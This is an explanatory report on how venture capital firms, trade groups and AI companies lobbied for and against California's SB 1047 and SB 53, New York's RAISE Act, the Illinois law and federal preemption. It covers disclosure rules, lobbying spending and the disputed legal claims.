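# Industry and venture capital lobbying against binding frontier AI safety law

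## Frontier AI safety laws and the ways companies can oppose them

A frontier AI safety law is a statute that places duties on the developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier models, and lets the government penalise developers that neglect those duties. These laws address rare but very large harms, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without human supervision. California, New York and Illinois have passed such laws, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the American Enterprise Institute's comparison of the three. Congress has not passed one. Since 2024, venture capital firms, startup investors and some AI companies have worked to stop such laws, narrow them before they pass, or persuade Congress to override them (preemption). Other AI companies and donors have lobbied and spent money on the opposite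 side.

### What the laws require

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, and New York later amended its own law to resemble it. The statute, as copied in the online archive AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Most of the duties fall only on developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

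Such a company must write and publish a safety plan, called a "frontier AI framework". The plan must describe how the company tests a model for dangerous capabilities, which results would count as alarming, what safeguards it would then apply, and how it protects the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. The company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model. If a developer loses control of a model and the model injures someone, the developer must report the incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The state attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

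SB 53 lets each company choose its own tests and thresholds instead of setting a standard for how safe a model must be. The state then checks what the company discloses. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend this arrangement in *Trust but Verify*, arguing that the companies hold much of the technical expertise. But a company that fails to follow its own published framework violates the law.

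SB 53 differs from a voluntary commitment mainly in being legally enforceable. In May 2024, 20 leading AI companies signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine such texts by the think tank CSIS, places the commitments among the least demanding. They already covered a safety plan, risk assessment, safeguards and publication, so a company that kept them had done much of what SB 53 requires. But a company could later weaken its Seoul promises without legal penalty, whereas SB 53 requires a company that materially changes its plan to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. California's legislators explained in the statute that they acted because, although the major developers had begun to publish frameworks voluntarily, not all of them reported consistently or fully enough.

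A fine of one million dollars is less than 0.2 per cent of the yearly revenue of any company large enough to owe it, so the prospect of a public lawsuit probably matters more than the fine.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). CSIS reports that developers will have 72 hours to report an incident. Penalties are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Illinois has the same penalties, but from 2028 it will also require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year. Neither New York nor California has an equivalent requirement, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate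 Frontier AI*. California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

### Who opposes them, and why

Some opponents, such as venture capital firms and startup incubators, have only an indirect stake. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), the firm of Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, holds shares in OpenAI and in many smaller companies. Y Combinator gives very young companies money and training in return for shares. Neither trains frontier models, and few startups have revenue near $500 million. But a startup that builds its product on another company's model has reason to care if a law makes that model more expensive, delays its release or makes it harder to obtain.

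The worry is strongest for open models, which anyone can download and the developer cannot recall. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) mostly rebuts critics of SB 1047, but it grants that the bill would have made open release harder in cases where a jury found the release careless. Investors also hope that some of their companies will one day grow past the threshold.

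Large AI companies, which would have to write the safety plans and face the lawsuits, have split over these laws. IBM and Meta opposed New York's bill, arguing that it would burden small developers, PYMNTS reported. Alex Bores, the state assemblyman who co-sponsored the bill, replied that it applied only to companies spending at least $100 million to train frontier models. Anthropic supported SB 53, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the Illinois law. Companies that already publish a safety plan lose little when a law requires one, and they may gain if the law also binds a less careful rival. Critics of Anthropic suspect it of such a motive, according to Citation Needed, a website that tracks the technology industry's election money.

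A company can accept the duties in state AI safety measures but oppose the states' power to impose them, so calling it "for" or "against" those measures can be too coarse. In June 2026, for example, OpenAI proposed that Congress write the substance of the California, New York and Illinois measures into federal law and then preempt the states. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) annotated the plan.

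Trade associations speak for their members as a group, so an association's position does not show what any one member thinks. NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and the Chamber of Progress opposed the Illinois bill, arguing that compulsory audits were premature because there were no certified auditors, agreed methods or settled safety standards to audit against. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, calls this argument weak because the audits do not start until 2028 and only check whether a company follows its own plan. This answers the objection about timing better than the one about standards, since the article concedes that several companies' published plans are too vague to audit.

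The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, objected to two California laws on AI auditors from September 2026, saying that a California-only regime would add to a patchwork of rules while national and international standards were still being developed. OpenAI supported both laws, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

Opponents often want a bill changed and would settle for that, so counting only defeated bills would miss some of their influence. On SB 53, the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group were opposed outright, while the CCIA, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce were "oppose unless amended". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the official analysis of the bill, lists what the bill's backers gave up "to address opposition concerns". They dropped a requirement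 for independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.

### Four channels of influence

**Registered lobbying.** Federal law doesn't limit what a company may spend to lobby Congress and federal agencies, but it requires disclosure. According to the Clerk of the House's *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), a person becomes a lobbyist for a client if they make more than one contact with officials covered by the act and spend at least 20 per cent of their time for that client on lobbying over any three months. A lobbying firm must register for a client once its lobbying income from that client passes $3,500 a quarter. A company with in-house lobbyists must register once it spends more than $16,000 a quarter on lobbying. Each state sets its own rules for lobbying its legislators.

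Every quarter the registrant files a lobbying report, form LD-2. It gives one total, a good-faith estimate rounded to the nearest $10,000. It also lists the lobbyists, the chambers of Congress and agencies they contacted, and the specific issues, with any bill numbers. The form does not divide the total among those issues, so a company that spent nine-tenths of its lobbying budget on chip exports and one-tenth on preemption would list both without an amount for either.

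Filers also don't have to state on the form which side they took. The Clerk tells them to describe the issue and not just list a bill number, but "preemption of state AI laws" is a sufficient description whether the lobbyist argued for or against preemption. Anthropic files these reports too, so listing an AI bill is not evidence that the filer opposed it.

Adding all the lobbying reports together counts some dollars twice, because a company must include the fees it pays to outside lobbying firms, which report the same money as income, and the share of its trade association dues that goes to lobbying. Companies may also choose between accounting methods, so two companies with identical spending could report quite different figures. Those that use the tax code's definitions must include spending on state and local lobbying and on appeals to the public, while the lobbying act's method excludes,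 for example, the fees for placing advertisements.

**Public campaigns and open letters.** A company may also address the public directly, again without a spending limit and with limited disclosure duties. The Clerk's guidance gives the example of a corporation that pays one firm to help write a lobbying plan and another to place advertisements urging citizens to contact their representatives. The corporation counts the cost of the plan in its lobbying total, but not the media fees. The signatories of an open letter are public, but no federal filing has to disclose who drafted it or paid to circulate it.

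**501(c)(4) groups** are nonprofits, named after a section of the tax code, that may lobby freely and do some election work as long as elections are not their main purpose. They generally don't have to disclose their donors to the public. Both of the AI industry's rival election networks have one. Build American AI is part of the Leading the Future network, which opposes stricter state rules, and Public First Action is part of the network that wants stronger safeguards. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress — before Congress reshapes AI* reports that Anthropic's $20 million donation to Public First Action is publicly known because Anthropic announced it.

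If such a group employs lobbyists, it must register and file reports like anyone else. As an exception to donor secrecy, it must then name any organisation that gives more than $5,000 in a quarter towards its lobbying and also takes an active part in planning or supervising that work. Donating alone does not count as taking part.

**Super PACs.** A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. Super PACs date from 2010, when the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* ruling ended a ban on corporate spending for or against candidates and a lower court's *SpeechNow* decision allowed unlimited contributions to fund such spending (Congressional Research Service, 2023). The spending must be independent expenditures, made without coordinating with any campaign. Political Law Briefing's *Setting Up and Operating a Federal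 Super PAC* (2026) defines these as payments for messages that expressly call for a named candidate to win or lose.

Super PACs must report their donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which publishes the names. However, *From Dysfunctional to Destructive* (2025), by the Campaign Legal Center, which favours stricter campaign finance rules, warns that corporations and billionaires can still hide behind "straw" donors, who pass on somebody else's money as their own. Enforcement also lapsed during the 2026 election. In October the FEC had only two members left and could not enforce the law, according to CBS News' *the nation's campaign finance regulator can't enforce the law* (2026). By 7 December, the Senate was still only preparing to vote on restoring the FEC's quorum, according to Greenwood's *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote* (2026).

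### Following $1 million

Suppose that an investment firm with shares in AI startups has $1 million to spend against a federal frontier safety law.

An investor opposed to an AI safety bill might hire a lobbying firm for a year at $250,000 a quarter. Four public reports would name the investor as the client and list $250,000 each. The reports would show which lobbyists worked for the investor, which issues they raised, and whether they contacted the House, the Senate or an agency. If the firm also lobbied on other issues for the investor, a reader could not tell how much of the $1 million concerned AI safety, or that the investor opposed the bill. If the investor had lobbyists on its own staff, its own quarterly reports would include the same $250,000 in a larger total.

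Now suppose the investor gives the million to a 501(c)(4) group, which spends $400,000 on its own lobbyists and $600,000 on television time for advertisements asking viewers to call Congress. If the group used the lobbying act's own accounting method, its lobbying reports would show roughly $400,000, under the group's name, and omit the $600,000. The investor would not have to be named anywhere, including in the advertisements, as long as it left the planning of the lobbying to the group.

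The public would learn the most about a donor who gave to a super PAC. FEC records would show the investor's name, the amount and the date. If the super PAC then spent the money attacking a candidate who favoured the law, its filings would show the candidate's name, the sum and that the spending opposed the candidate. The filings would not show the link to the law, since the advertisements could be about health care or immigration and never mention AI.

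The last two routes can also be combined. The investor gives to the nonprofit, which then gives to the super PAC, within the limits on the nonprofit's election work. Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* notes that the original source of a super PAC's money does not necessarily become public. This arrangement is one reason, because the super PAC correctly reports the nonprofit, not the investor, as its donor.

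## The campaign against California's SB 1047 in 2024

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The legislature passed it at the end of August, and Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Wiener and the Assembly's committees rewrote the bill several times before it passed, so a claim that was fair in June could be wrong by August.

### What the final bill required

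The bill's duties fell on developers of "covered models". The version sent to Newsom, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), defined these as models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million. A company that fine-tuned a covered model, meaning it trained the model further on new data, also counted as a developer if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations costing more than $10 million.

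SB 1047 would have required a developer, before training a model, to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write and publish a safety protocol. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The developer would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent such harm, and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of it. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year.

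The attorney general could seek up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and up to 30 per cent for later ones. For a model that barely crossed the threshold, those maximums would be $10 million and $30 million.

### From the Senate to the governor's desk

The Senate passed the bill 32–1 in May, and serious opposition began when it reached the Assembly. On 19 June, Anjney Midha of a16z said in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (2024) that the bill would make developers liable for what other people did with their models. Two days later, Y Combinator published a letter against the bill signed by more than 140 AI startup founders, according to Politico's *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024). Luther Lowe, Y Combinator's head of public policy, called it a grassroots letter that had "bubbled up" in less than 48 hours,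 but BNN Bloomberg's *Startups Get Their Own DC Advocate With Y Combinator's Luther Lowe* (2024) lists orchestrating a pressure campaign against SB 1047 among his duties.

Wiener answered both firms on 1 July in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024). He disputed their claims one by one and complained that neither had sent him detailed amendments, although he had first approached Y Combinator in 2023. On 2 August a16z (2024) replied with a 14-page letter from its chief legal officer. The firm wrote that it managed investments in nearly 100 AI developers, and that the bill did cover startups and violated the US Constitution. The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA) sent its own letter opposing the bill four days later.

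Members of Congress also opposed the bill. Representative Zoe Lofgren wrote to Wiener on 7 August and Representative Ro Khanna issued a statement on 13 August, according to the footnotes of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Newsom Letter SB 1047*. Both also signed a letter to Newsom with other California members. According to Lovely's *Lies and deception*, a commentary hostile to a16z, they wrote that the bill "requires firms to adhere to voluntary guidance" from a federal standards agency. The bill only told developers to consider such guidance. Representative Nancy Pelosi then opposed the bill, citing the letter and an article by the Stanford AI researcher Fei-Fei Li, whose company's investors include a16z. OpenAI cited Pelosi and the other representatives in its August letter opposing the bill.

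Supporters also campaigned. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, co-sponsored the bill, and the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton endorsed it. In one poll, 77 per cent of likely voters supported the bill, but the Center commissioned and paid for the poll, so the figure deserves some caution.

The Assembly passed the bill 48–16 on 28 August, and the Senate approved the amended version the next day. On 12 September, NVCA (2024) asked Newsom to veto the bill, warning that it would drive investment to other technology hubs.

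California's lobbying filings give only a rough idea of the money involved. KQED's *How California Lawmakers' AI Bills Could Set a New Code of Conduct* reports that OpenAI hired its first Sacramento lobbyist that spring. Lovely reports that a16z hired one of Newsom's closest advisers as a lobbyist. Google reported nearly $11 million in state lobbying from July to September, compared with $6.2 million in all the years from 2005 to 2023, according to LAist (2024). But the $11 million can't all be attributed to SB 1047, because it is a company-wide total and Google was also fighting a proposal to make large platforms pay for California journalism. Lobbying totals are an even poorer guide to the efforts of a16z and Y Combinator, which relied heavily on open letters, podcasts, social media and a website.

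### Four disputed claims

Y Combinator falsely claimed in a letter that founders could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software", as quoted in Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill*. The bill at the time required a senior officer to certify compliance under penalty of perjury. In California, perjury means stating something as true while knowing it to be false, so an honest failure to foresee misuse would not have been a crime.

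In its August letter, a16z largely accepted this point about intent but made a narrower argument. Officers would have had to describe in the certificate the size of possible harms and the chance that their safeguards would fail. An officer who left out a remote danger might fear prosecution, so lawyers would tell startups to list every conceivable risk, making the certificates less informative. The worry about paperwork is reasonable, though Brookings notes that prosecutors rarely charge perjury. The August amendments replaced the certificate with an ordinary statement of compliance, which removed the bill's only criminal penalty.

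Wiener and a16z disagreed about whether the bill covered startups. Wiener wrote that it covered only models costing over $100 million to train. a16z replied that it applied to fine-tuning "regardless of training costs", and was right on this narrow point because the July text, available in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024), set the threshold for fine-tuning at 3 × 10^25 operations and gave no dollar figure.

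The venture capital firm a16z wrongly claimed that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would be subject to the law. The duties fell on developers, and a company that fine-tuned a model below the bill's limit for fine-tuning was not a developer. The firm also warned that at least three existing models exceeded 3 × 10^25 operations, naming Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and, probably, OpenAI's GPT-4. But those companies had trained the models from scratch, for which the bill's threshold was 10^26 operations and $100 million.

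The dispute was partly over what counts as a startup. Several companies in a16z's portfolio had raised well over $100 million to pay for training. If one of them had spent that much on computing for a single model, the bill would have covered it, however young the company was. Wiener's assurance that startups were exempt was therefore true only if such a company no longer counted as a startup.

SB 1047's shutdown duty would amount to a ban on open-source release if it covered copies that strangers had downloaded, because a developer cannot switch those off. Y Combinator's letter called the "kill switch" a possible de facto ban. Earlier versions of the bill had limited the duty to computers in the custody, control or possession of the developer or a computing-cluster operator, according to the text reproduced in Zvi's *SB 1047 Is Weakened*. On 20 June, the day before the letter appeared, the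 Assembly replaced that definition of a shutdown with a list: the training of a covered model, "a covered model", and all derivatives "controlled by a developer".

The second item had no such limit, and a16z read it literally, as covering the original model wherever it ran. But the bill counted an unmodified copy as a derivative, which suggests that downloaded copies were exempt. Brookings calls the text ambiguous, which seems right. Wiener had told the two firms that the recent amendment made the exemption "crystal clear", but that amendment had introduced the ambiguity. The final bill resolved it by adding "controlled by a developer" to the second item.

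According to Lovely, a16z said that developers had to prove that a model "can't possibly be used" for any of the hazardous capabilities in the bill. The early versions did contain a demanding test, but only for an exemption from many of the bill's duties. To qualify, a developer had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability. A developer that could not do so could still train the model under the ordinary safety duties. The Assembly removed the exemption in June.

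Lovely reports that by the time a16z made its claim, the bill required "reasonable assurance" and specified that this did not mean "full certainty or practical certainty". The claim therefore misdescribed the text. The bill's final version required "reasonable care" instead. According to Brookings, the misrepresentation probably helped bring about that change, which made the standard somewhat less rigorous but more familiar to courts.

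### A startup that spends $2 million on fine-tuning

Suppose a startup has raised $100 million and spends $2 million of it on computing power to fine-tune an open model. Suppose also that another company spent $150 million training that model with more than 10^26 operations, so that it is a covered model. (In July 2024 this was hypothetical, since Wiener wrote that no publicly released model had used that much.)

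In its August letter, a16z interpreted the law as applying to a startup that modifies a covered model. The bill's defenders would say that a startup has no duties as a developer if it fine-tunes the model with less than $10 million of computing, because the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* states that nobody below that threshold is a developer.

The final text supports the defenders. The test doesn't depend on how much money a company has raised, and $2 million is well below $10 million. The July text gives the same result. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, $2 million buys 2 × 10^24, or one-fifteenth of the fine-tuning limit. This startup would have reached the limit only if computing had become fifteen times cheaper.

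Still, prices fall, and from 2027 a new state body, the Frontier Model Division, could have changed the limit, so a future startup could have crossed it cheaply. The August amendments addressed this by adding the $10 million floor, which no agency could alter, according to the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*.

The startup might still have lost access to the model, because the original developer also had to take reasonable care over derivatives and could have decided not to release the model openly. Even the final bill is unclear about how far that duty extended. Read literally, its definition of a derivative includes fine-tuned copies only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which looks like a drafting error.

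### Objections that hold up better

The bill was vague about how much safety was enough. *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* objects that developers had to adopt protections "appropriate in light of the risks" when leading researchers disagreed about what would be appropriate. Changing the standard to "reasonable care" helped, since courts have applied it for centuries. The final bill also listed factors for courts to consider, including whether a developer's protocol was worse than those of companies with comparable models. But precedents about car crashes and medical errors don't establish how many tests are enough for a model that might help someone make a pathogen, so the first developer to be sued would have found out in court.

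Compliance costs were the objection in which a16z had the most direct interest. The firm wrote that large companies have "armies of lawyers" while startups must pay outside counsel, so the bill would favour big technology companies. Fixed costs do weigh more on smaller firms, but the $100 million threshold limits the effect. If lawyers, testing and an audit cost $2 million, that would add at most 2 per cent to the computing costs of a covered model trained from scratch. The argument is stronger for a young company just above the threshold that has to compete with Google.

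The broadest objection was that the state should regulate uses of AI, not its development. According to a16z, American law usually intervenes when a product reaches consumers, whereas SB 1047 imposed duties before training and even on models that nobody would ever sell. *Blenders Versus Bombs* compares a model to an electric motor, because inspecting a motor doesn't show whether the blender it goes into is safe. This argument is persuasive for the many harms that depend on how someone uses the model, such as discrimination in hiring, but less so for the catastrophes that SB 1047 targeted. A person building a biological weapon will ignore rules about use, and the developer of an open model is the last party able to test it before that person gets it. Existing laws ban such weapons, as a16z pointed out, but those laws don't require anyone to check the model.

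The bill's opponents partly contradicted each other on whether it would reach companies outside California. Y Combinator warned in its letter that those companies would be free of the burden. Wiener replied that the bill applied to any developer doing business in the state. In its August letter, a16z objected that the text contained no such condition. It also argued both that developers could escape the bill by leaving California and that the bill placed an unconstitutional burden on interstate commerce. The bill's definition of "developer" indeed mentions no link to California. The bill was vetoed, so no court considered the constitutional question.

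### The amendment Anthropic requested

Anthropic, not the investors, requested the August amendment that Brookings considers the most significant of all. Under the earlier text, the attorney general could sue a developer for negligent safety practices before any harm occurred. The final bill let the attorney general recover civil penalties only if a violation had caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. According to Brookings, this change significantly reduced the protection the bill offered.

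Brookings describes the amendment as a limit on when the attorney general could sue at all. The final text is a little stronger, because it lists court orders separately and does not require harm for them. The attorney general could arguably still have asked a judge to stop a violation before it caused harm. Anthropic later told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", Pluribus News reports.

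Some amendments made the bill stricter. The Assembly expanded the bill's protections for whistleblowers after employees of AI companies published an open letter in June, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). In August the legislature moved the first mandatory audits forward from 2028 to 2026.

### Newsom's reason and the lobby's arguments

The investors' main argument against the bill was that it covered too many companies. Newsom's main objection in his veto message was nearly the opposite, that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that this could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous. His objection suggests that he did not believe the bill would have regulated ordinary startups.

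Some of the opponents' other arguments were closer to Newsom's. Y Combinator's letter had questioned whether 10^26 operations was a good measure of risk. The *CA SB 1047 AI bill coalition letter* (2024), published by the International Center for Law & Economics, pointed out that computing costs fall quickly, so a competitor might train a model six months later and escape regulation. Newsom also complained that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting. In August, NVCA's *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (2024) had criticised it for not focusing on "specific high-risk applications".

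The overlap doesn't prove that Newsom took these ideas from the lobby, since researchers with no such stake made similar arguments. The lobby may still have succeeded despite the mismatch on startups, because a governor need not state every reason for a veto. The opposition of Pelosi and other prominent Democrats may also have made this veto politically easier. Nichole Rocha, a technology policy advocate who followed the bill closely, told BNN Bloomberg that Y Combinator's campaign was particularly influential, though her informed opinion is not direct evidence of what persuaded Newsom.

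The campaign did not persuade most legislators. Assembly committees approved the bill 9–1 in July and 11–3 in August, according to FastDemocracy (2024), and the full Assembly then passed it by three to one. The campaign more visibly affected the bill's text, where the perjury clause, the shutdown definition and the fine-tuning limit all changed after opponents attacked them. After the veto, Newsom commissioned a report on frontier AI policy. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, drew on that report and left out liability for catastrophic harm, which Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass* describes as the most controversial provision of SB 1047.

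## Federal lobbying and the effort to override state AI laws

From 2025, investors and several AI companies pressed Congress and the White House for a federal law overriding state AI laws. Defeating SB 1047 had taken a campaign in one state, and California could pass another bill the next year. A federal law would override such legislation in every state.

### What the companies spent

The table gives each company's federal lobbying spending in millions of dollars, on all subjects.

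| | 2024 | 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 24.3 | 26.3 | 13.1 |
| Alphabet (Google) | 14.9 | 16.6 | 9.4 |
| Microsoft | 10.3 | 10.1 | 5.6 |
| Nvidia | 0.6 | 5.0 | 2.6 |
| OpenAI | 1.8 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| Anthropic | 0.7 | 3.1 | 3.6 |
| a16z | 1.8 | 3.5 | 0.7 (first quarter only) |

Most of the 2025 figures come from *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories* by Issue One, a group that campaigns against money in politics. The 2024 figures are calculated from the changes it reports. The 2026 figures combine Tech Oversight's list for the first quarter with Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). Anthropic's earlier totals are sums of its quarterly filings. For a16z, The American Bazaar gives $950,000 for 2023 and $1.8 million for 2024. The 2025 figure is calculated by subtracting those amounts from the three-year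 total of $6.24 million in *Marc Andreessen*, a critical profile by the Revolving Door Project.

Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, the most of any big technology company (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million that quarter, 23 per cent more than in the second, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). That implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, but Issue One's figures for the same three companies add up to $4.4 million. POGO may have counted the fees of outside lobbying firms twice, since a company's own total already includes them. Either way, POGO's $7.5 million isn't directly comparable with the figures in the table.

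Much of this money had nothing to do with safety law. Meta was also lobbying over children's online safety, where, according to Issue One, it sought immunity from lawsuits. Nvidia's spending grew nearly eightfold in a year when Washington was debating which chips the company could sell to China. POGO's total combines Nvidia's spending with that of Anthropic, which lobbies for tighter limits on those sales while Nvidia lobbies for looser ones. Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026) reports a record $130 million of AI lobbying in 2025, but lobbying reports don't divide spending by issue, so totals like this can't show how much companies spent on preemption.

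The companies also disagree about safety duties. a16z lobbied against SB 53, which Anthropic supported. OpenAI accepts disclosure duties but wants the federal government to set them. Anthropic is a large spender too, and it spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, and more than OpenAI. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI Action, was therefore wrong when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

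### Reading the reports line by line

OpenAI's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the last quarter of 2025 reports $890,000 in lobbying expenses and names four lobbyists. OpenAI listed artificial intelligence, cloud computing, infrastructure, cybersecurity, copyright and privacy under the issue headings for the computer industry, copyright, and science and technology. Its lobbyists contacted both chambers of Congress, the White House Office and the Departments of Commerce and Labor. OpenAI named no bill and did not mention state laws.

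During those three months House leaders tried to put preemption into the defence bill, and President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. The report doesn't show whether OpenAI lobbied for either. The contact with the White House may have concerned the order, data centres or copyright.

Andreessen Horowitz's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the same quarter is weak evidence that the firm lobbied for preemption through the defence bill for fiscal year 2026, which House leaders wanted to use for that purpose. Three of the report's eight entries concern cryptocurrency, and its main entry on AI reads only "Artificial intelligence issues; open-source artificial intelligence". The report lists the defence bill under aerospace and homeland security, but Andreessen Horowitz's *Lobbying Report* (2025) for the first quarter of 2025 lists it under the same headings. The firm signed that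 earlier report in April, months before anyone tried to attach preemption to the bill. It also invests in defence companies, so it may have had another reason to lobby on the bill.

Even a long list of bills may not show what a company lobbied for. Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the second quarter of 2026 lists twelve numbered bills: three on chips and export controls, three on defence and intelligence, three on jobs, two on children's safety and one on critical infrastructure. Work on federal safety duties or preemption could fall under the general entry on AI "Legislation, Regulations and Standards", but Anthropic did not have to state what it wanted.

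Spending is also a poor measure of access. In the first quarter of 2026, a16z spent less than half as much as Anthropic. Yet current and former aides told Bloomberg Law that a16z was regularly the first outside group that top White House officials and senior Republican congressional staff called about AI (*Andreessen Horowitz's Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy*, 2026). According to the Revolving Door Project, one anonymous former White House official went further and said that Collin McCune, the firm's chief lobbyist, could veto AI proposals, though McCune has no formal veto. Marc Andreessen also sits on the president's council of science and technology advisers. A lobbying report lists only the offices that a firm's registered lobbyists contacted, so Andreessen's own conversations with officials need not appear.

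### How SB 53 and the RAISE Act changed before signature

The two laws the industry most wanted overridden had already lost many of their stricter provisions. In California, a16z paid Axiom Advisors $360,000 from 2025 to lobby against SB 53 and on several other bills, including ones on copyright, automated decisions and children's chatbots. In August 2025, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat a company as complying with state rules if it had joined a federal testing agreement or signed the European Union's code of practice.

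The legislators gave the critics part of what they wanted by dropping independent audits and cutting the maximum penalty to $1 million. The final law, SB 53, doesn't contain the general exemption OpenAI sought, but it lets the state accept an incident report made under an equivalent federal rule. Large developers must publish a safety framework and regularly send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. They may not punish employees who report such risks. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

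New York's bill changed more. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 barred developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to replace much of the text with language from SB 53. The amended law drops the ban and lowers the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. New York also created an office within its financial regulator to oversee developers.

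The Revolving Door Project attributes the narrowing of the RAISE Act to lobbying by a16z, OpenAI and others. a16z paid one Albany firm $50,000 to work on the act, and another $20,000 in early 2026 to work on a group of AI bills that included the amendments. The timing fits that explanation, but Hochul also had her own reason to prefer California's text, since matching another state's law made hers easier to defend against complaints about conflicting state rules.

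According to a news article reposted by Encode, an advocacy group that supports AI safety laws, both laws "largely reflect" OpenAI's preferred policies after substantial input from its lobbyists. They require transparency and create little new liability for catastrophes. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, then turned to Illinois, where OpenAI endorsed a bill modelled on the two laws. This strategy makes state laws more alike, which weakens the case for overriding them.

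In Illinois, groups that a16z backs disagreed publicly about the bill. Build American AI supported it, while the American Innovators Network, a lobbying coalition that includes a16z, criticised it. The Revolving Door Project reports that the journalist Ian Krietzberg suggested a16z was trying "to hedge its bets".

### The attempts at preemption

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Senator Ted Cruz then made the moratorium a condition for receiving federal broadband money, so that it could pass under the Senate's budget rules. Minkin's *As Washington Debates Major Tech and AI Policy Changes* describes the moratorium as "heavily backed by Big Tech". Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly opposed it, as did attorneys general from both parties and a group of Republican governors.

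The Senate removed the preemption provision by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July. That margin understates support for preemption. Senator Marsha Blackburn had just abandoned a compromise with Cruz on a five-year ban, which left him without the votes to keep the provision, and Cruz himself voted to remove it.

In November 2025 House Republican leaders, with Trump's support, considered adding preemption of state AI laws to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Andreessen wrote that month that "a 50-state patchwork is a startup killer". By the end of the year a16z's lobbyists included Benjamin Napier, who until 2025 had been floor director for House majority leader Steve Scalise, one of the main advocates of using the defence bill. Napier gave a16z a route to Scalise's office, though his part in the attempt, if any, is not public. Scalise gave up the plan in early December after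 members of both parties objected.

On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones. The order also put some states' broadband money at risk. Bloomberg reported that a16z had helped influence its contents, according to the Revolving Door Project. A president can't repeal a state law, and a state can keep enforcing one unless a court stops it or Congress overrides it, so Issue One overstates the order's effect in calling it a moratorium that "blocks" state protections. Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week after the order, and SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026.

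In March 2026 the White House released a framework asking Congress to override state laws that place undue burdens on AI and to stop states from regulating how developers build models. States would keep general laws, such as those that protect children. The framework proposed no new federal regulator. The Revolving Door Project found that the American Innovators Network paid the lobbying firm S-3 Group $10,000 in the same quarter to lobby for preemption of state laws. This is one of the few payments that can be tied to preemption, and it is far smaller than the companies' total lobbying spending.

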